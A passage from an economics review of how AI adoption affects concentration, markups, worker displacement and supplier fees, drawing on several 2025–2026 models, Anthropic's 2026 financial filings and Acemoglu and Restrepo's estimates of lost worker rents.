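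Markups could rise even as concentration falls. If AI spreads because the technology itself becomes cheaper, every firm that uses it has a lower cost per unit and charges a higher markup. In the model, these higher markups outweigh the shift of sales to smaller firms, so the sales-weighted average markup keeps rising after concentration starts to fall. If AI spreads because the fixed cost falls, existing users' unit costs hardly change. The average markup then rises while the new adopters are large, and falls once low-markup firms start to adopt AI and gain sales. The same adoption rate can therefore occur with rising or falling markups.

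### What the industry regressions found

Firooz, Leduc and Liu compare the model with data on listed US companies. They measure AI use by the share of a firm's online job advertisements that list AI skills, and relate changes in that share to changes in concentration and markups across industries. The table shows the changes associated with a one standard deviation larger rise in that share, with standard errors in brackets. The Herfindahl index, a common measure of concentration, is the sum of firms' squared market shares.

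| Outcome | Industries with at least five firms, 2010–2018 | The same, 2019–2025 | All industries, 2010–2018 | The same, 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top firm's share of sales | 0.081 (0.017) | 0.001 (0.013) | 0.056 (0.016) | −0.018 (0.018) |
| Log of Herfindahl index | 0.262 (0.042) | 0.006 (0.038) | 0.204 (0.067) | −0.025 (0.042) |
| Log of markup | 0.052 (0.027) | 0.042 (0.015) | −0.002 (0.016) | 0.035 (0.015) |

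In the main sample of just under 90 industries, a one standard deviation larger rise in AI hiring was associated with an 8-point larger rise in the top firm's share of sales before 2019, and with essentially no difference afterwards. This fits the idea that smaller firms have begun to catch up. In the later period, markups still rose about 4 percent more in industries where AI hiring grew more.

The authors conclude that markups have moved with AI use since 2010, and that cheaper AI has therefore been the main driver of adoption. The evidence for the early years is weak. The markup estimate for 2010–2018 is significant only at the 10 percent level, and it vanishes when they include industries with fewer than five firms, although they describe their results as robust to this change. Even a solid correlation in those years would not show that cheaper AI drove adoption, because the model predicts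 rising markups at low adoption whatever the driver. The later period is more informative because markups kept rising with AI use after concentration stopped doing so.

As the authors say, these correlations may not reflect causal effects. A boom in demand for an industry's products could both raise its markups and pay for AI specialists. Job advertisements are also better for identifying firms that build their own AI systems than firms that buy them ready-made, and publicly listed companies are mostly large.

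The markup here is also an imperfect measure of rents, because it is sales divided by the cost of goods sold, which leaves out much of a company's spending on research, software and administration. If a firm replaces production workers with a system that it books as overhead, its measured markup rises even if its profit does not. In the ten-task example, the large firm's markup rises when it automates, but half of the extra $16 a unit pays the fixed cost.

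### Layoffs that shrink everyone's market

In all these models, the income that displaced workers lose has little effect on what firms can sell. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas make that effect the centre of theirs. A sector has N identical firms, each with L tasks and one worker per task. An automated task saves w − c, and integration cost rises in the way described earlier. Workers spend part of their income on the sector's product, and in the basic version owners spend none of theirs on it. Each task that a firm automates therefore reduces spending in the sector by

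ℓ = (share of income that workers spend in the sector) × (share of the lost wage that nothing replaces) × w.

New jobs and government transfers can replace some of the lost wage. All N firms sell at the same price, so each receives 1/N of total spending and bears 1/N of any fall in it.

When a firm automates one more task, it gains w − c, pays kα to integrate it, and loses ℓ/N in sales. It stops when the gain equals the two costs, which gives the rate that each firm chooses:

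α = (w − c − ℓ/N) / k.

If the firms chose a common rate to maximise their joint profit, they would count the whole of ℓ:

α = (w − c − ℓ) / k.

When both rates lie between 0 and 1, the difference between them is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k. It is zero for a monopolist and grows with the number of firms, because each firm then bears a smaller share of the damage it causes.

The paper's illustrative parameters, scaled to a wage of $10 a task, are c = $3 and k = $10, with workers spending half of their income in the sector and recovering 30 percent of lost wages. This makes ℓ = 0.5 × 0.7 × $10 = $3.50. The last two columns give changes from a position with no automation, averaged over all tasks:

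| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Change in profit per task | Change in workers' income per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the joint-profit rate) | 35% | +$0.61 | −$2.45 |
| 2 | 52.5% | +$0.46 | −$3.68 |
| 7 | 65% | +$0.16 | −$4.55 |
| Very many | 70% | $0.00 | −$4.90 |

With very many firms, the owners' entire gain disappears, although each automated task still saves $7 in running costs. If nothing replaced the lost wages, ℓ would be $5 and owners would lose $1.05 a task compared with no automation. The price falls here because customers have less money, whereas in the competitive case of the previous section, rents vanished because lower costs led to lower prices.

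Knowing all this doesn't help the firms. The formula for a firm's automation rate doesn't include its rivals' rates, so a firm's choice doesn't depend on what it expects the others to do. A promise to automate less wouldn't last either, since any firm would gain by breaking it.

So-so technology gives the worst results. Suppose c is $8 and integration costs nothing. With seven firms, each saves $2 per automated task and bears only $0.50 of the resulting loss in demand, so all of them automate everything. Each ends up $1.50 per task worse off than if none had automated.

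Free entry does not solve the problem, and in one case the threat of automation protects profits by keeping new firms out, even though no firm automates. Suppose c is still $8, but workers spend all their income in the sector, so ℓ is $7. Automation then pays only if there are four or more firms. Suppose also that each firm has 1,000 tasks, outside customers spend $60,000, and entering costs $12,000. Three firms earn $20,000 each and employ people for every task. A fourth would enter if nobody automated, because it would earn $15,000. But with four firms, all would automate and earn only $10,000 each, less than the cost of entry, so the fourth stays out. The three firms each keep $8,000 after the cost of entry.

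### Do owners really spend so little?

The basic model assumes that workers and owners differ in their marginal propensity to consume, the share of an extra dollar that a household spends. Owners probably do spend a smaller share than workers, but the model's assumption that they spend nothing in the sector is extreme. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax it by letting owners spend a share h of their profits there. In the formula for each firm's rate, N(1 − h) + h then replaces N. Firms behave as if they had fewer competitors, while the joint-profit rate does not change.

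The effect is surprisingly small. With seven firms, the share of tasks automated falls from 65 percent to 61 percent if owners spend half of their profits in the sector, which is also the share of their income that workers spend there. It falls to 48 percent if owners spend nine tenths, still well above the 35 percent that would maximise joint profit. This is because owners gain little from the last tasks that a firm automates. The first task saves $7, and owners who spend half of that make up for the $3.50 that displaced workers no longer spend. Once the firm has automated 61 percent of its tasks, integrating another costs about $6.10. Owners then gain only $0.90 and spend $0.45 of it, while workers' spending still falls by $3.50.

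This calculation leaves out other people's spending. The $6.10 goes to engineers and software firms, and the $3 running cost goes to whoever supplies the machines and the power. In the model, none of that money returns to the sector, but it may be spent in another sector, raising sales there. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a model with many sectors would show a larger problem, because layoffs in one reduce spending in all the others. They are right if owners and suppliers save most of what they gain and nobody borrows those savings to spend or invest. Otherwise, spending elsewhere replaces much of the lost demand.

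They also call the result a deadweight loss, meaning a loss that benefits nobody, but this goes too far. In the basic model, each firm still makes as much as before, and the price drops until buyers take all of it. Customers whose incomes have not changed pay less for the product, so they gain some of what the owners lose.

The remedy also depends on whether displacing workers reduces spending. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas calculate that a tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N) on each automated task, or $3 with seven firms, would bring every firm to the automation rate that maximizes joint profit. Firooz, Leduc and Liu find that a subsidy of about 3 percent of AI users' revenue would be best. In their model, a single household receives all wages and profits and spends everything, so displacement cannot reduce demand, and the main problem is that firms with high markups produce too little.

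If the layoff trap is real, profits should fall in industries with many competing firms as layoffs mount. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking at customer support, software services and the back offices of financial firms, but they accept that displacement has not yet been large or fast enough to show the effect. The regressions for 2019–2025 are mild evidence against this prediction, since markups rose more where AI hiring grew more. But a firm's markup can rise while its profit falls if it has to cover larger fixed costs.

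## When the seller of the technology has market power

An AI company charges other firms a fee to use its technology, as an inventor does when licensing a patent, and the fee determines how much of the saving from automation those firms keep.

### The highest fee an adopter will pay

A firm will pay for a technology only up to what it saves by using it, compared with the next best way of doing the task. In the ten-task example, a person costs $10 a task and running the machine costs $6, so the highest fee is $4. If a rival's machine could do the task for $7, the highest fee would be $1. In general it is

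min(w, c′) − c,

where c′ is the cost of doing the task with the best alternative technology, including any fee for it.

A fixed cost of adoption lowers the limit on what a seller can charge. The firm that made 1,000 units a year saved $16,000 and spent $8,000 on installation, so it would pay a seller at most $8,000, or $2 a task. A firm that makes 2,000 units could pay $3 a task, and one that makes 500 could pay nothing. A seller that has to charge every firm the same fee therefore either leaves some of the saving with the large firms or loses the smaller ones.

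Competition among adopters can let the seller charge more than the technology is worth to them as a group. In the constant-markup market, each firm earned $25,000 whether none or all of them automated, but a lone holdout earned only $12,400. Once its rivals have the machines, each firm would therefore pay up to $12,600 a year for access to them. A seller that charged this much would leave every firm with about half the profit it made before the machines existed.

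### A foreign supplier with two fees

Firms that lose half their profit may close, and the survivors then sell more. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) includes this effect in a model of a country that buys its AI from a single foreign company. The country has two sectors, both of which sell only at home. In the first, skilled and unskilled workers produce ordinary services under competition. In the second, many firms each sell their own version of a product at a constant markup. AI can replace all the unskilled workers in the second sector, who then have to find work in the first.

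The supplier charges each firm a yearly access fee, φ, plus a usage fee, p, on each unit the firm produces with AI. Each firm also pays its own government a yearly licence fee, F, which the government returns to households. Anyone may start a firm, so firms enter until profit before these fixed fees just covers F + φ. The owners of adopting firms therefore never earn a rent. The supplier has no costs in the model, so all the fees it collects are profit.

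The ten-task product fits this set-up. Suppose skilled workers do six of the tasks, for $60 a unit, and unskilled workers do the other four, for $40. There are 100 firms with F = $25,000, and buyers spend $12.5 million a year in total. The elasticity of substitution between products, σ, is 5. Without AI, each firm sells 1,000 units at $125, earns $25,000 and pays all of it for its licence. With AI, a unit costs $60 + p.

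Firms use AI only if none of them would gain by going back to people while its rivals kept using AI. A firm that went back would save the access fee but lose sales because of its higher unit cost. Athey and Scott Morton show that firms stay with AI as long as

p ≤ m × [F/(F + φ)]^(1/(σ − 1)) − (skilled wages per unit),

where m is what a unit would cost to make with people at current wages. With no access fee and m = $100, the usage fee can be as high as $40, exactly the unskilled wages that AI replaces. With an access fee of $10,000, the highest usage fee is about $32.

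Wages are now lower than they were before AI because displaced workers crowd into the other sector. If this lowers the cost of an unskilled task from $10 to $9, a firm could go back to people for $96 a unit, and the highest usage fee the supplier can charge drops from $40 to $36. Widespread adoption therefore weakens the supplier's position a little. If a government hired displaced workers as carers at better pay, firms would have to pay more to go back to people, and the supplier could raise its fee.

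### Why the supplier charges up to the limit

Households in the model spend a fixed share of their income on the second sector, so when prices there rise, they buy fewer units but spend the same amount. The supplier's revenue therefore depends on the share of a firm's unit cost that goes to AI fees. A fee of $24 is 29 percent of a unit cost of $84, and a fee of $36 is 37.5 percent of a unit cost of $96, so the higher fee brings in more revenue.

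High fees reduce the country's income, and with it spending on the product, which could lead the supplier to charge less than the limit. Athey and Scott Morton find that this matters less when the sector takes a moderate share of spending and skilled wages are a large part of its costs. But they assume that the sector's share of spending is fixed, which is a strong assumption. If higher prices sent many buyers elsewhere, the supplier might do better with a lower fee.

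Textbook advice to a monopolist with two fees is to keep the usage fee low and collect its profit through the access fee, which does not affect how much each customer produces. That advice takes the number of customers as given. Here, a higher access fee drives firms out of the market, so the supplier has a reason to use both. The table shows what it could collect from combinations at the limit, with the unskilled task at $9 and total spending held at $12.5 million:

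| Usage fee per unit | Highest access fee per firm | Firms | Usage revenue ($ thousand) | Access revenue ($ thousand) | Total ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $36 | none | 100 | 3,750 | 0 | 3,750 |
| $27 | $12,100 | 67 | 3,103 | 814 | 3,917 |
| $24 | $17,600 | 59 | 2,857 | 1,035 | 3,892 |
| $12 | $54,000 | 32 | 1,667 | 1,709 | 3,376 |

Without regulation, the supplier would choose something close to the second row. If a regulator capped the usage fee at $24, the supplier would raise its access fee and lose less than 1 percent of its revenue. A cap of $12, less than half what it would like to charge, would reduce its revenue by 14 percent, and a ban on access fees would reduce it by 4 percent.

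Buyers don't gain from a cap on one fee either. Lowering the usage fee from $36 to $24 cuts the product's price from $120 to $105, but it also cuts the number of versions from 100 to 59. Under the model's assumptions about how much people value variety, these two changes cancel out exactly all along the limit. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that a regulator has to control both fees.

### Unit cost, variety and income

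They sum up the effect on the whole country in a ratio of real income with AI to real income without it. If b is the share of income that households spend on the second sector's products, the ratio is

(unit cost without AI / unit cost with AI)^b × [F/(F + φ)]^(b/(σ − 1)) × (national income with AI / national income without AI).

The first term is the gain from cheaper production. The second is the loss of variety when access fees leave room for fewer firms, and it equals 1 if there is no access fee. The third covers wages and licence fees, but leaves out everything paid to the foreign supplier. (Higher income also supports more firms, so the model's entry equation implies an exponent slightly above 1 on the last term, where the paper has exactly 1. The difference is small.)

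Suppose households spend a quarter of their income on these products, which makes national income $50 million. Suppose also that unskilled workers earn 30 percent of it, that their wages fall by a tenth once firms adopt AI, and that skilled wages stay the same:

| | AI is free | Usage fee of $36 | Usage fee of $24, access fee of $17,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit cost term | 1.136 | 1.010 | 1.045 |
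| Variety term | 1 | 1 | 0.967 |
| Income term | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.949 |
| Real income compared with no AI | 1.10 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Free AI makes the country 10 percent richer, while AI at the highest usage fee makes it 2 percent poorer. In the second case, products get slightly cheaper only because wages have fallen. The third column looks worse still because 41 firms have closed and no longer pay for licences. That result depends on the arbitrary assumption that F is a licence cost. If F were the cost of real resources, such as a factory, closing firms would free those resources for other uses.

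The same calculation works for a single group of workers if the last term uses that group's income. An unskilled worker whose only income is a wage gains about 2 percent if AI is free, because cheaper products more than make up for the lower wage. With a usage fee of $36, the same worker loses about 9 percent. If wages had fallen by more than about 12 percent, the worker would lose even with free AI.

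The outcome for the country depends heavily on the fees going abroad, which at $36 a unit come to about 7 percent of national income. If people in the country owned the supplier, the country's 2 percent loss would become a gain of about 5 percent. Unskilled workers would still be 9 percent worse off unless they owned shares or the government taxed the profit and shared it out. Athey and Scott Morton say that treating AI as imported suits countries that play no part in producing it, and may also be a fair approximation where domestic profits do not circulate widely.

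### AI that domestic workers make

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) centres its model on the people who build AI. It sorts workers into three groups by how their work relates to AI. Substitutable workers, such as translators and customer service staff, do tasks that AI can also do. Complementary workers, such as machine learning engineers, are needed to build AI but are also useful in other firms. The third group, which includes nurses and teachers, neither builds AI nor competes with it, and its wages rise in line with total output.

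AI and substitutable workers are perfect substitutes in producing final goods. As long as firms use both, neither can be cheaper than the other, so the wage of a substitutable worker equals the price of the AI that could do the same work. When AI gets cheaper, that wage falls. Complementary workers' wages rise, because AI developers and other firms compete to hire them.

This process has three stages, separated by two thresholds of AI productivity. Below the first threshold, AI costs more than the people it would replace, so nobody makes it. Between the two, workers gradually move into building AI, and substitutable workers' wages keep falling even though output grows. Above the second, all substitutable workers have left final goods production, and their wages rise with output again. The second threshold exists only if substitutable workers can also help build AI, for example by testing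 it. In one of the paper's examples, where both groups matter equally in building AI, the thresholds are at productivity levels of 2 and about 3.5.

Jackson and Kanik use a simpler example for monopoly, which omits the third group and has only complementary workers build AI. Complementary and substitutable workers are equally numerous and equally important in making final goods, so each group earns half of output before AI arrives. One complementary worker can make enough AI to replace A substitutable workers. Firms start to use AI when A passes 1, and there is no second threshold.

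A monopolist gains by holding AI back. If it makes less, the price of AI stays higher. It also hires fewer complementary workers, which keeps down the wage it pays them. When A is 4, competing AI firms would employ 37.5 percent of complementary workers, and the monopolist employs about 18 percent. Solving the example at three levels of productivity gives these incomes for every $100 of output before AI:

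| AI productivity (A) | AI market | Substitutable workers | Complementary workers | Monopoly profit | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Competition | $35.4 | $70.7 | none | $106.1 |
| 2 | Monopoly | $41.9 | $59.6 | $3.0 | $104.5 |
| 4 | Competition | $25.0 | $100.0 | none | $125.0 |
| 4 | Monopoly | $34.7 | $72.1 | $11.8 | $118.6 |
| 8 | Competition | $17.7 | $141.4 | none | $159.1 |
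| 8 | Monopoly | $27.9 | $89.5 | $26.4 | $143.8 |

Substitutable workers start with $50 and lose in every row, but they lose less under monopoly because firms replace fewer of them and AI's higher price keeps their wage from falling as far. Complementary workers are worse off under monopoly than under competition, and total output is lower, by about 10 percent when A is 8.

### Whether monopoly profit can pay for the losses

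Since total output rises, taxes and transfers could leave both groups of workers better off than before AI. Under competition there is no profit to tax, so the taxes must fall on complementary workers. Jackson and Kanik find that the tax rate needed to keep substitutable workers at their old income first rises and then falls. In the example, it is 21 percent of complementary workers' wages when A is 2, peaks at 25 percent when A is 4, and falls to 23 percent when A is 8, because by then the taxed wages have grown faster than the losses. The rate needed to share output equally between the groups is higher and never falls, going from 25 percent to 37.5 percent to about 44 percent at the same values of A.

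Near the start of adoption, a monopolist's profit is far too small for a tax on it to cover the losses of substitutable workers. When A is 1.1, these workers have lost about $1.18 for every $100 of original output, and the monopolist earns about 6 cents. When A is 1.2, the workers have lost $2.23 and the profit is 21 cents. The losses grow roughly in proportion to how far A has passed the threshold, while profit grows with the square of that distance because both the amount of AI sold and the margin on each unit start from zero.

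Profit is smaller than substitutable workers' losses until A reaches about 5.9. When A is 4, for example, profit is $11.8 and the losses are $15.3. Once A reaches 5.9, a tax on profit alone could cover the losses. Below that level, the government would also have to tax complementary workers. A tax on complementary workers alone would be enough at every level of A, since their gains always exceed substitutable workers' losses.

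Complementary workers would still prefer competition. If the government kept substitutable workers at $50 when A is 8, complementary workers would have $109 left under competition, $81 under monopoly if the government took half of the profit, and $67 if it took none. A price cap at the competitive level would also leave them $109. So would a 100 percent profit tax, but only because Jackson and Kanik assume that a monopolist with nothing to gain from any level of output would choose the competitive one, when it could just as well produce nothing.

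Reaching the same ratio between the two groups' incomes requires a lower tax on complementary workers under monopoly than under competition, because monopoly has already narrowed the gap.

These taxes have no side effects in the model because people work the same amount whatever they earn and the monopolist didn't have to pay to invent AI. If it had, part of the profit in the table would repay that cost, and taxing that profit heavily might discourage the next invention. Jackson and Kanik leave open whether monopoly speeds up AI development enough to make up for the lost output.

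### Why the two papers disagree about displaced workers

Both papers find that AI can lower the wages of the workers it replaces, but they differ on whether those workers are better or worse off when the seller charges more for it.

The main reason is how firms adopt AI. Athey and Scott Morton treat adoption as all or nothing. Once the firms in a sector use AI, they have no unskilled jobs left, and raising the fee from $24 to $36 does not bring any back. Displaced workers pay more for the product. Firms would rehire people only if the fee went above the limit, and the supplier has no reason to raise it that far. In Jackson and Kanik's model, firms use AI and people side by side, so every rise in the price of AI makes workers relatively cheaper.

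A simpler version of Athey and Scott Morton's model supports this explanation. When firms in that version can adjust their mix of AI and workers gradually, a higher AI price usually helps the unskilled workers whom cheap AI had hurt. But if AI is so cheap that it has also replaced most skilled workers, a higher price shrinks a sector that mainly employs unskilled workers, and their wages fall further. The all-or-nothing model has an exception in the other direction. If the services sector needs skilled and unskilled workers in nearly fixed proportions, high fees push skilled workers back into it, which can raise demand for unskilled workers there.

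Where the profit goes matters less to this disagreement. Foreign ownership makes the country poorer in Athey and Scott Morton's model, but keeping the profit in the country would not raise the pay of a displaced worker who owns no shares.

The two results may apply to different stages of the same process. While a call centre is still deciding how many of its calls to hand to AI, expensive AI saves jobs. Once it has handed over all its calls and let the staff go, a higher AI fee mostly raises the call centre's prices. Even in the early stage, protecting workers through a monopoly is wasteful if the government can make transfers, because competition produces more output. With the right taxes, both groups of workers could have more than under monopoly.

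### What AI sellers earned in 2026

Large revenue does not mean that AI companies earn rents, since they also have very large costs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published detailed accounts in October and November 2026 when it applied to sell its shares on the stock market. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports revenue of almost $17 billion for the third quarter, twelve times as much as a year earlier, and an operating loss. The table also draws on Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, for the margins, and on Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, and Sacra for the cost of computing:

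| | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Operating profit | $974 million | −$567 million |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

The company blamed the loss mainly on two items. It bought $5 billion of computing at short notice, which cost much more than computing under its long-term contracts, and it recorded $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' charitable donations. Adding back only the donations gives a profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8 percent of revenue. The adjusted margin is higher because it also leaves out pay in shares, which is a real cost to the owners. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* has a much larger number in its headline. That margin cannot be profit after all computing costs, because those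 costs took up about 48 percent of revenue in the second quarter and 58 percent in the third.

It is hard to say whether the 8 percent contains any rent. Some of the computing goes into training future models, and a company that counts this investment as a current cost looks less profitable than it is. But the profit also has to repay years of earlier losses, and the successful companies' accounts leave out what failed competitors spent. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had an operating loss of $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025, according to audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified (capefearadvisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*).

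Competition seems to limit what sellers can charge. According to Anthropic's filing, price cuts on new models and contractual discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million, or roughly 3 percent, between the second and third quarters. Nolan suggests that rivals' price cuts may be responsible, although lower prices on new models could also reflect lower running costs. Most of the company's revenue comes from usage fees, based on the amount of text and other data its models process, and a smaller part comes from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its customers can leave at any time. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it lost ground to OpenAI and others in the third quarter, partly because of the quality of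 its models. When customers can switch this easily, a seller can charge only for its lead over the next best model, not for the whole saving on wages.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could tighten this limit. A firm that uses one pays for computing and installation but owes the developer no fee, so c′ is only the real cost of running the model. Athey and Scott Morton expect such models to restrain prices, and they mention Meta's Llama and the Chinese company DeepSeek. They restrain prices less for work that only the best models can do.

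The same paper also describes concentration at several stages of AI production. A few companies supply the leading models, Nvidia dominates advanced chips, and a small number of firms control the operating systems and office software through which many people use AI. A rent can therefore arise at one stage even if competition removes it at another. The extra that Anthropic paid for computing at short notice may be such a rent, going to whoever had spare computers during a shortage, or it may just be the normal price of flexibility. Jackson and Kanik argue that even when competing firms produce AI, part of the gain goes to the owners of any scarce inputs it needs, such as specialised computing equipment, energy or land.

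Anthropic owns little equipment. Its capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million because it rented most of its computing from other companies. But by November it had committed to spending $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that about $70 billion of this is due within 12 months, which is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. According to Tully, the company cannot cancel 70 percent of the $630 billion in contracts listed in its first filing. In a price war, revenue would fall while these costs stayed the same, and the owners would bear the loss.

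Investors nonetheless expected large rents. Tully put Anthropic's anticipated value at $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion, while Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of that on hand. If anyone could build an equivalent company at a similar cost, competition would keep it from being worth so much more than investors had put in. Future profits may never justify the valuation, but early shareholders who sell at that price will still have gained, at the expense of their buyers.

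## Wages above the market rate as a source of the firm's gain

A firm that automates a job saves the whole wage, including any worker rent, which is the amount above what the worker could earn elsewhere. Suppose a job pays $30 an hour, the worker's next best job pays $20, and a machine can do the same work for $25. If the firm buys the machine, it gains $5 an hour, while the worker moves to the other job and loses $10. Together, the firm and the worker are $5 an hour worse off.

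That $5 is a loss to society as a whole. The original work still gets done, and the worker now produces something worth $20 elsewhere, but the machine uses up $25 of equipment, energy and other inputs.

If v is what the worker could earn in the next best job, the firm gains w − c, the worker loses w − v, and society gains v − c. The results for other machine costs are:

| Machine cost (c) | Firm's gain | Worker's loss | Society's gain |
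|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $15 | $10 | $5 |
| $20 | $10 | $10 | $0 |
| $25 | $5 | $10 | −$5 |

The firm compares the machine's cost, c, with the wage it pays, so it automates whenever c is below $30. Society gains only when c is below $20. With the $15 machine, $10 of the firm's gain is a transfer from the worker and $5 is new value. With the $25 machine, the firm's entire gain comes from the worker, and a tax that took all of that gain would raise only half of what the worker lost.

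The worker would rather accept $24 than lose the job, and the firm would rather pay $24 than buy the $25 machine. If they agreed on that wage, the owners would gain $6 at the worker's expense without automating anything. Wasteful automation therefore requires something that stops the wage from falling, such as a union contract. Acemoglu and Restrepo treat the premium as fixed. They say their results hold as long as the premium doesn't adjust fully, except in models where firms and workers bargain efficiently. *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (2025) instead makes worker rents part of the contract that a firm designs when its workers know things it does not. Automation then also affects incentives, which works against displacing workers.

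### Why firms automate high-premium jobs first

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, the $30 job has a wedge of 1.5 because it pays 1.5 times the base wage. More people want such jobs than can get them, because a firm hires only until the last worker's output is worth the wage. The last person hired at $30 therefore adds $30 of output, while an equally able person in a $20 job adds $20. This means the economy in the model has too few $30 jobs to begin with, so getting rid of them doesn't in itself make it more efficient.

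Suppose the same kind of worker holds jobs that pay $20, $24 and $30, and a new machine can do half of the jobs at each level for $25. Firms use it only for the $30 jobs, where it costs less than the worker. Acemoglu and Restrepo prove more generally that if inventions are spread evenly across jobs with high and low wedges between pay and the market rate, the jobs that firms automate have higher wedges than average. They also find that US industries with higher worker rents automated more.

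Losing jobs that pay above the market rate has a third effect on a group's average wage, besides displacement and productivity. If machines replace workers in a fraction δ of the group's jobs, and those jobs paid a fraction ρ more than the workers' alternatives, the average wage falls by a further ρ × δ. For example, if a group loses 10 percent of its jobs and those jobs paid a 35 percent premium, its average wage falls by another 3.5 percent.

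If the extra $10 an hour only made up for the job's danger, the worker would lose nothing by moving to another job, and the firm's $5 would be a gain to society.

### Estimating the premium in the lost jobs

Acemoglu and Restrepo compare 500 groups of US workers between 1980 and 2016, grouped by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the US. Because they have no direct record of which tasks machines took over, they use data on robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery to estimate how far automation lowered labour's share of income in each of 49 industries. They then assign the lost tasks to groups according to who did routine work in each industry in 1980. This assumes that firms automated only routine tasks, and that every group within an industry lost its routine tasks at the same rate. By this measure, workers in the middle and lower middle of the pay scale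 lost 15 to 20 percent of their tasks.

When a group lost 10 percentage points more of its tasks than other groups, its average wage fell by about 19 percent relative to theirs. Acemoglu and Restrepo use two methods to find out how much of this fall was lost worker rent.

One test compares workers within a group. Those at the bottom of the group's pay range earn no premium, so their pay changes only with the base wage. Further up, pay also falls because high-premium jobs disappear. At the very top, pay may hold up better because machines still can't do some of the best-paid jobs. The data fit this pattern. For every 10 percentage points of tasks lost to automation, wages fell by about 16 percent in the lower part of the range, by 25 to 30 percent between the 70th and 90th percentiles, and by about as much at the 99th percentile as at the bottom.

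With further controls, the wage at the 30th percentile fell by 15.3 percent, which they take as the change in the base wage. The average wage fell by 19 percent, or 3.7 percentage points more. If losing 10 percent of its jobs lowers a group's average pay by an extra 3.7 percent, those jobs must have paid about 37 percent more than the alternatives. The extra 3.7 points are about a fifth of the total fall, so they attribute one fifth of the exposed groups' relative wage decline to lost worker rents.

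The other method assigns each job a fixed premium and tests whether groups that lost more tasks moved into jobs with lower premiums. It uses four stand-ins for the premium: pay differences between industries and occupations for similar workers, the pay people lose after a layoff, and two quit rates, since people rarely leave a job that pays more than they could get elsewhere. For example, jobs whose monthly rate of moves to other employers is one percentage point lower tend to pay 18.9 percent more. For every ten percentage points of tasks a group lost, its workers moved into jobs where that rate was 0.15 points higher, which implies a premium of about 28 percent in the jobs they lost.

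| Evidence used | Estimated premium | After adjusting for job quality |
|---|---|---|
| Wage changes within groups | 37% | 28% |
| Pay differences between industries and occupations | 39% | 37% |
| Pay lost after a layoff | 20% | 19% |
| Moves to another employer | 28% | – |
| Voluntary moves into unemployment | 45% | – |

The job-quality adjustment relies on a 1977 survey of working conditions. The 35 percent premium is a central estimate. A joint estimate from the full model is also 35 percent, with a standard error of 12 percentage points, so the true premium could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 58 percent.

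The two methods support each other. The second counts only moves between jobs, so if employers had mainly cut the premiums in jobs that survived, for instance because unions had weakened, only the comparison within groups would show a loss. Neither method fully rules out other causes of moves between jobs. Imports also closed factories that paid well, and controlling for each group's share of manufacturing jobs in 1980 may not remove all of that effect.

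### From lost premiums to inequality and productivity

To estimate automation's share of the rise in inequality, Acemoglu and Restrepo predict how automation alone would have changed each group's wage and compare the predictions with the actual changes. Lost tasks and changes in the mix of industries would by themselves account for 63 percent of the differences in wage growth between groups. But displaced workers compete for other groups' work, which spreads the losses and lowers the figure to 42 percent. Including lost worker rents raises it to 52 percent, because the groups that lose them can't pass any of that loss on to others. With other assumptions about how easily groups or industries substitute for each other, the total is 44 or 45 percent.

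Automation cut the real wages of men without a college degree by 8 percent, but would have cut them by 2.4 percent if workers had not lost these premiums. These men's real wages fell by 6.5 percent from all causes combined. Automation raised average wages across all workers by about 0.5 percent, instead of the 4.5 percent expected without the lost premiums.

The 52 percent covers only gaps in average pay between groups of workers, not differences within groups or any profits that went to owners. Dizikes (2026), in *Study*, a news report on the paper's publication, describes it too broadly as a share of the growth in income inequality.

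The productivity result comes from the same arithmetic as the $30 job. Suppose a job pays $135 and the worker could earn $100 elsewhere, a premium of 35 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that machines are 30 percent cheaper than the workers they replace, so the machine costs $94.50. The firm saves $40.50, the worker loses $35, and society gains $5.50. The lost premium offsets 86 percent of the saving. In the full model, lower costs from automation raised productivity by 3.0 percent over the 36 years, but moving people into jobs where they produced less reduced it by 2.7 percent, an offset of 90 percent. With a premium of 20 percent, the offset is about 60 percent.

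The published range of 60 to 90 percent therefore corresponds to premiums of 20 to 35 percent, although several of the estimates in the table are higher. At a premium of 50 percent, automation lowers productivity by about half a percent in the full model. The result is just as sensitive to the 30 percent saving, which comes from studies of industrial robots but is applied to every kind of automation, including office software, for lack of better data. If machines were 40 percent cheaper than workers, the $135 job would cost $81 to automate and the offset would be 65 percent. If they were 25 percent cheaper, society would lose slightly. There is much stronger evidence that automation removed well-paid jobs than that it did almost nothing for productivity.

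### Whether owners or buyers receive the premium

No firm in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model can charge more than its costs, so the whole $40.50 goes to buyers through lower prices and owners earn no automation rent. Dizikes quotes Acemoglu as saying that many managers might happily accept a 1 percent fall in productivity if profits rose. Profits can rise in that case only where something keeps prices from falling as far as costs, and Acemoglu and Restrepo leave market power over products to later research.

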